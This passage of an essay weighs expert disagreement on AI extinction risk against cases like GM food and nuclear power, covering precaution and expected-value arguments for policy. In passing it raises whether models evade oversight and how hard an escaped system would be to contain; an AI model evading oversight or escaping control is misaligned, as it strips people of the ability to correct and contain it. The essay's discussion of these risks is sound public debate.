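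Believers in almost any strange prophecy could say the same, but Karnofsky would answer that they must first try hard to prove themselves wrong. His foundation wrote long technical reports and sent most of them to outside reviewers. By his account, the reviewers raised significant disagreements but did not show that the reports contradicted any clear consensus. This is much more scrutiny than most such believers seek, though the test wasn't fully independent because the foundation chose the reviewers. A field has begun to form since then, with monthly expert panels and international reports, but it has so far mostly documented the disagreement.

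### Judging the arguments oneself

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recommend judging both sides' arguments directly rather than counting experts. They believe that the quality of the arguments is mostly clear from reading them, and they consider their own stronger.

Lewis asks anyone who tries this, "How are you better?" Economists were split when a poll asked 38 of them whether a minimum wage destroys jobs. They know the argument that it must, which many students learn in their first economics course and think settles the matter. An argument that fails to convince half the experts is probably not decisive. A layperson who reads about AI for a month and then takes a side adds one more opinion to the disagreement, and is less informed than most of the people already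 in it.

This objection is weaker for AI than for economics. The case that AI poses an extinction risk depends partly on technical claims, such as how training shapes a system's goals, but also on whether companies will be careless and whether governments will react in time. AI researchers have no great advantage over a well-read citizen in predicting what companies and governments will do. A layperson also has to use some judgement, even to decide who counts as an expert.

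Lewis offers a compromise that seems better than either extreme. You can work out for yourself which claims a conclusion depends on, then defer on each claim to the people who know about it. On AI, that would mean asking model testers whether models evade oversight, forecasters how fast AI is improving, and security specialists how hard it would be to contain an escaped system. Lewis mentions astronomers who supposedly thought space travel impossible. They knew how fast a rocket would need to go but not whether anyone could build one, so it made sense to defer to them only on the first question.

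The result would still be uncertain, since experts disagree about several of the parts, but it would at least show a layperson where they are relying on their own guesses. Someone who ends up at 90% or 0.01% should be able to name the claim they are much surer about than the specialists are.

### What the disagreement itself shows

Both sides think the lack of consensus supports them. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a sign that the technical field is immature. They say immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built an atomic bomb. They argue that AI is different because developers "grow" systems through training without understanding how they work inside. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* compares this to physicists who somehow grew larger and larger bombs while arguing about whether the radiation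 would kill distant civilians.

Disagreement among experts is weak evidence that their field is immature. Radiation science is a mature field, but its experts still argue about small doses some eighty years after Hiroshima because the effect is too small to measure. Disagreement shows that there is too little evidence to settle the question, which can happen in old fields and new ones. A better reason to think AI is an immature field is that its builders can't explain their own products.

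Yudkowsky and Soares also contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, where they think practically every scientist would have agreed that a global nuclear war risked catastrophe. But it was easier to predict what many bombs would do to many cities than it is to predict the goals of a new kind of machine.

They argue more convincingly that disagreement among experts isn't reassuring, because ignorance limits what people can build much less in AI than in most fields. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove their own thesis.

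Sceptics respond to the same disagreement by calling the risk speculative. "Speculative" can mean unobserved or unlikely, and the argument works only if it treats what is unobserved as unlikely. Nobody had observed a reactor meltdown at Fukushima before 2011 either. Narayanan and Kapoor compare an estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe to two people announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. They are right that a number without a method deserves no trust, but astronomers aren't split about an alien landing. If a quarter of them put the chance at one in five, most people would want to know why, even if the astronomers had no good method.

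How much the split among AI experts should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. They should become more worried if they assumed that experts all dismissed the danger, and less worried if they had heard only from Hinton. Past disagreements offer little further guidance. Scientists were divided over recombinant DNA in 1974 and over reactors in 1975, and neither technology led to a global catastrophe. But people can only look back on technologies that didn't wipe out humanity, so the past can't show how often experts are divided before one does.

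### Trusting experts on GM food but not on AI

It is inconsistent to tell people to trust scientists on GM food but set aside the experts on AI if the only reason is that the speaker likes one answer and not the other. Plenty of people probably do reason that way. Someone who quotes the National Academies on maize but calls Hinton a crank should explain why they trust one and not the other, as should someone who trusts Hinton but thinks that industry bought the toxicologists.

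But a single rule can justify treating the two cases differently. The rule, which is close to Lewis's, is to believe a claim as firmly as the experts' agreement warrants, after allowing for copying and bias. Large majorities of scientists agree that the GM foods now on sale are as safe as conventional ones, and several independent kinds of evidence support them, so a person who follows the rule will be confident that they're right. AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so the same person will be very uncertain about it, and will still be deferring to the experts as a group.

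The rule limits what people can believe or claim even when they are uncertain. It rules out treating the risk as zero, since many experts put it far above that, and announcing that "experts say there is a 20% chance". Where AI experts agree, the rule requires people to believe them. Someone who accepts the verdict on GM food should also accept that AI will probably cause at least one disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, because experts and superforecasters both say so.

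If we allow for bias in experts, anyone can dismiss an unwelcome consensus by claiming that money or groupthink produced it. We should therefore demand the same proof of bias for GM food and AI. For GM food, researchers have looked for the effect of industry money, and most of the studies without conflicts of interest were still favourable. For AI, people accuse both camps of bias, but nobody has measured how much it affects their estimates. Lewis adds that people who reject experts as biased also have to show that they are less biased themselves, which is much harder than showing that the experts are biased.

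### Acting without agreement

Uncertainty about the risk from AI doesn't settle what to do about it. The usual principle for such cases is precaution. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

Opponents of GM crops and nuclear power have relied heavily on the idea of precaution. The Cartagena Protocol on GM organisms is one example. Such caution about GM food was easier to defend in the 1990s, when hardly anyone had eaten it, than it is after three decades of experience, although it still makes sense to test each new trait. A government that considers only the dangers of the technology it is avoiding can also make people less safe while thinking it is being careful. A large reactor, for example, produces about 10 TWh of electricity a year.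 At the death rates that Hannah Ritchie compiled, replacing one with coal would raise expected deaths from about 0.3 a year to about 246. Even with the highest Chernobyl estimate that she and others have used, the reactor's figure would be under four.

The lesson from nuclear power is that before restricting a technology, we should compare its risks with those of whatever would replace it. For AI, that comparison is very uncertain. Slowing down would delay any medicines that AI helps to discover, and could let less careful developers take the lead. But extinction can't be reversed, whereas a company can withdraw a maize that might cause allergies, as happened with StarLink, and try again.

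One could try to settle this by calculating expected deaths. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Even if that risk is only the sceptics' 0.12%, the measure would save nearly a million expected lives out of eight billion. At $10 million for each death prevented, roughly the price implied by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example, it would be worth almost $10 trillion. If the risk is 20%, it would be worth more than the world produces in a decade. When the stakes are this large, almost any probability seems to justify almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God.

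The calculation also assumes that the measure would cut the risk by a tenth, and nobody knows whether it would. A badly designed restriction might do nothing or make things worse. Surveys measure how likely experts think extinction is, but a government needs to know how much a particular policy would change the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who criticised their essay agreed, but wanted the policies to help if the risk is high as well. These two tests are sensible together. Better security around AI experiments passes both, because it would have been worth paying for just to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Prompt reporting of incidents also passes both, but doing nothing fails the second.

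A ban on superintelligence is harder to judge. It would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit if the risk is negligible, but could be the most important law ever passed if the risk is 20%. People who agree about the probability can still disagree about the ban. Someone who believes the risk is 10% might oppose it because they expect governments to enforce it badly, while someone who believes the risk is 0.12% might support it because they don't think anyone has the right to risk everyone else's lives.
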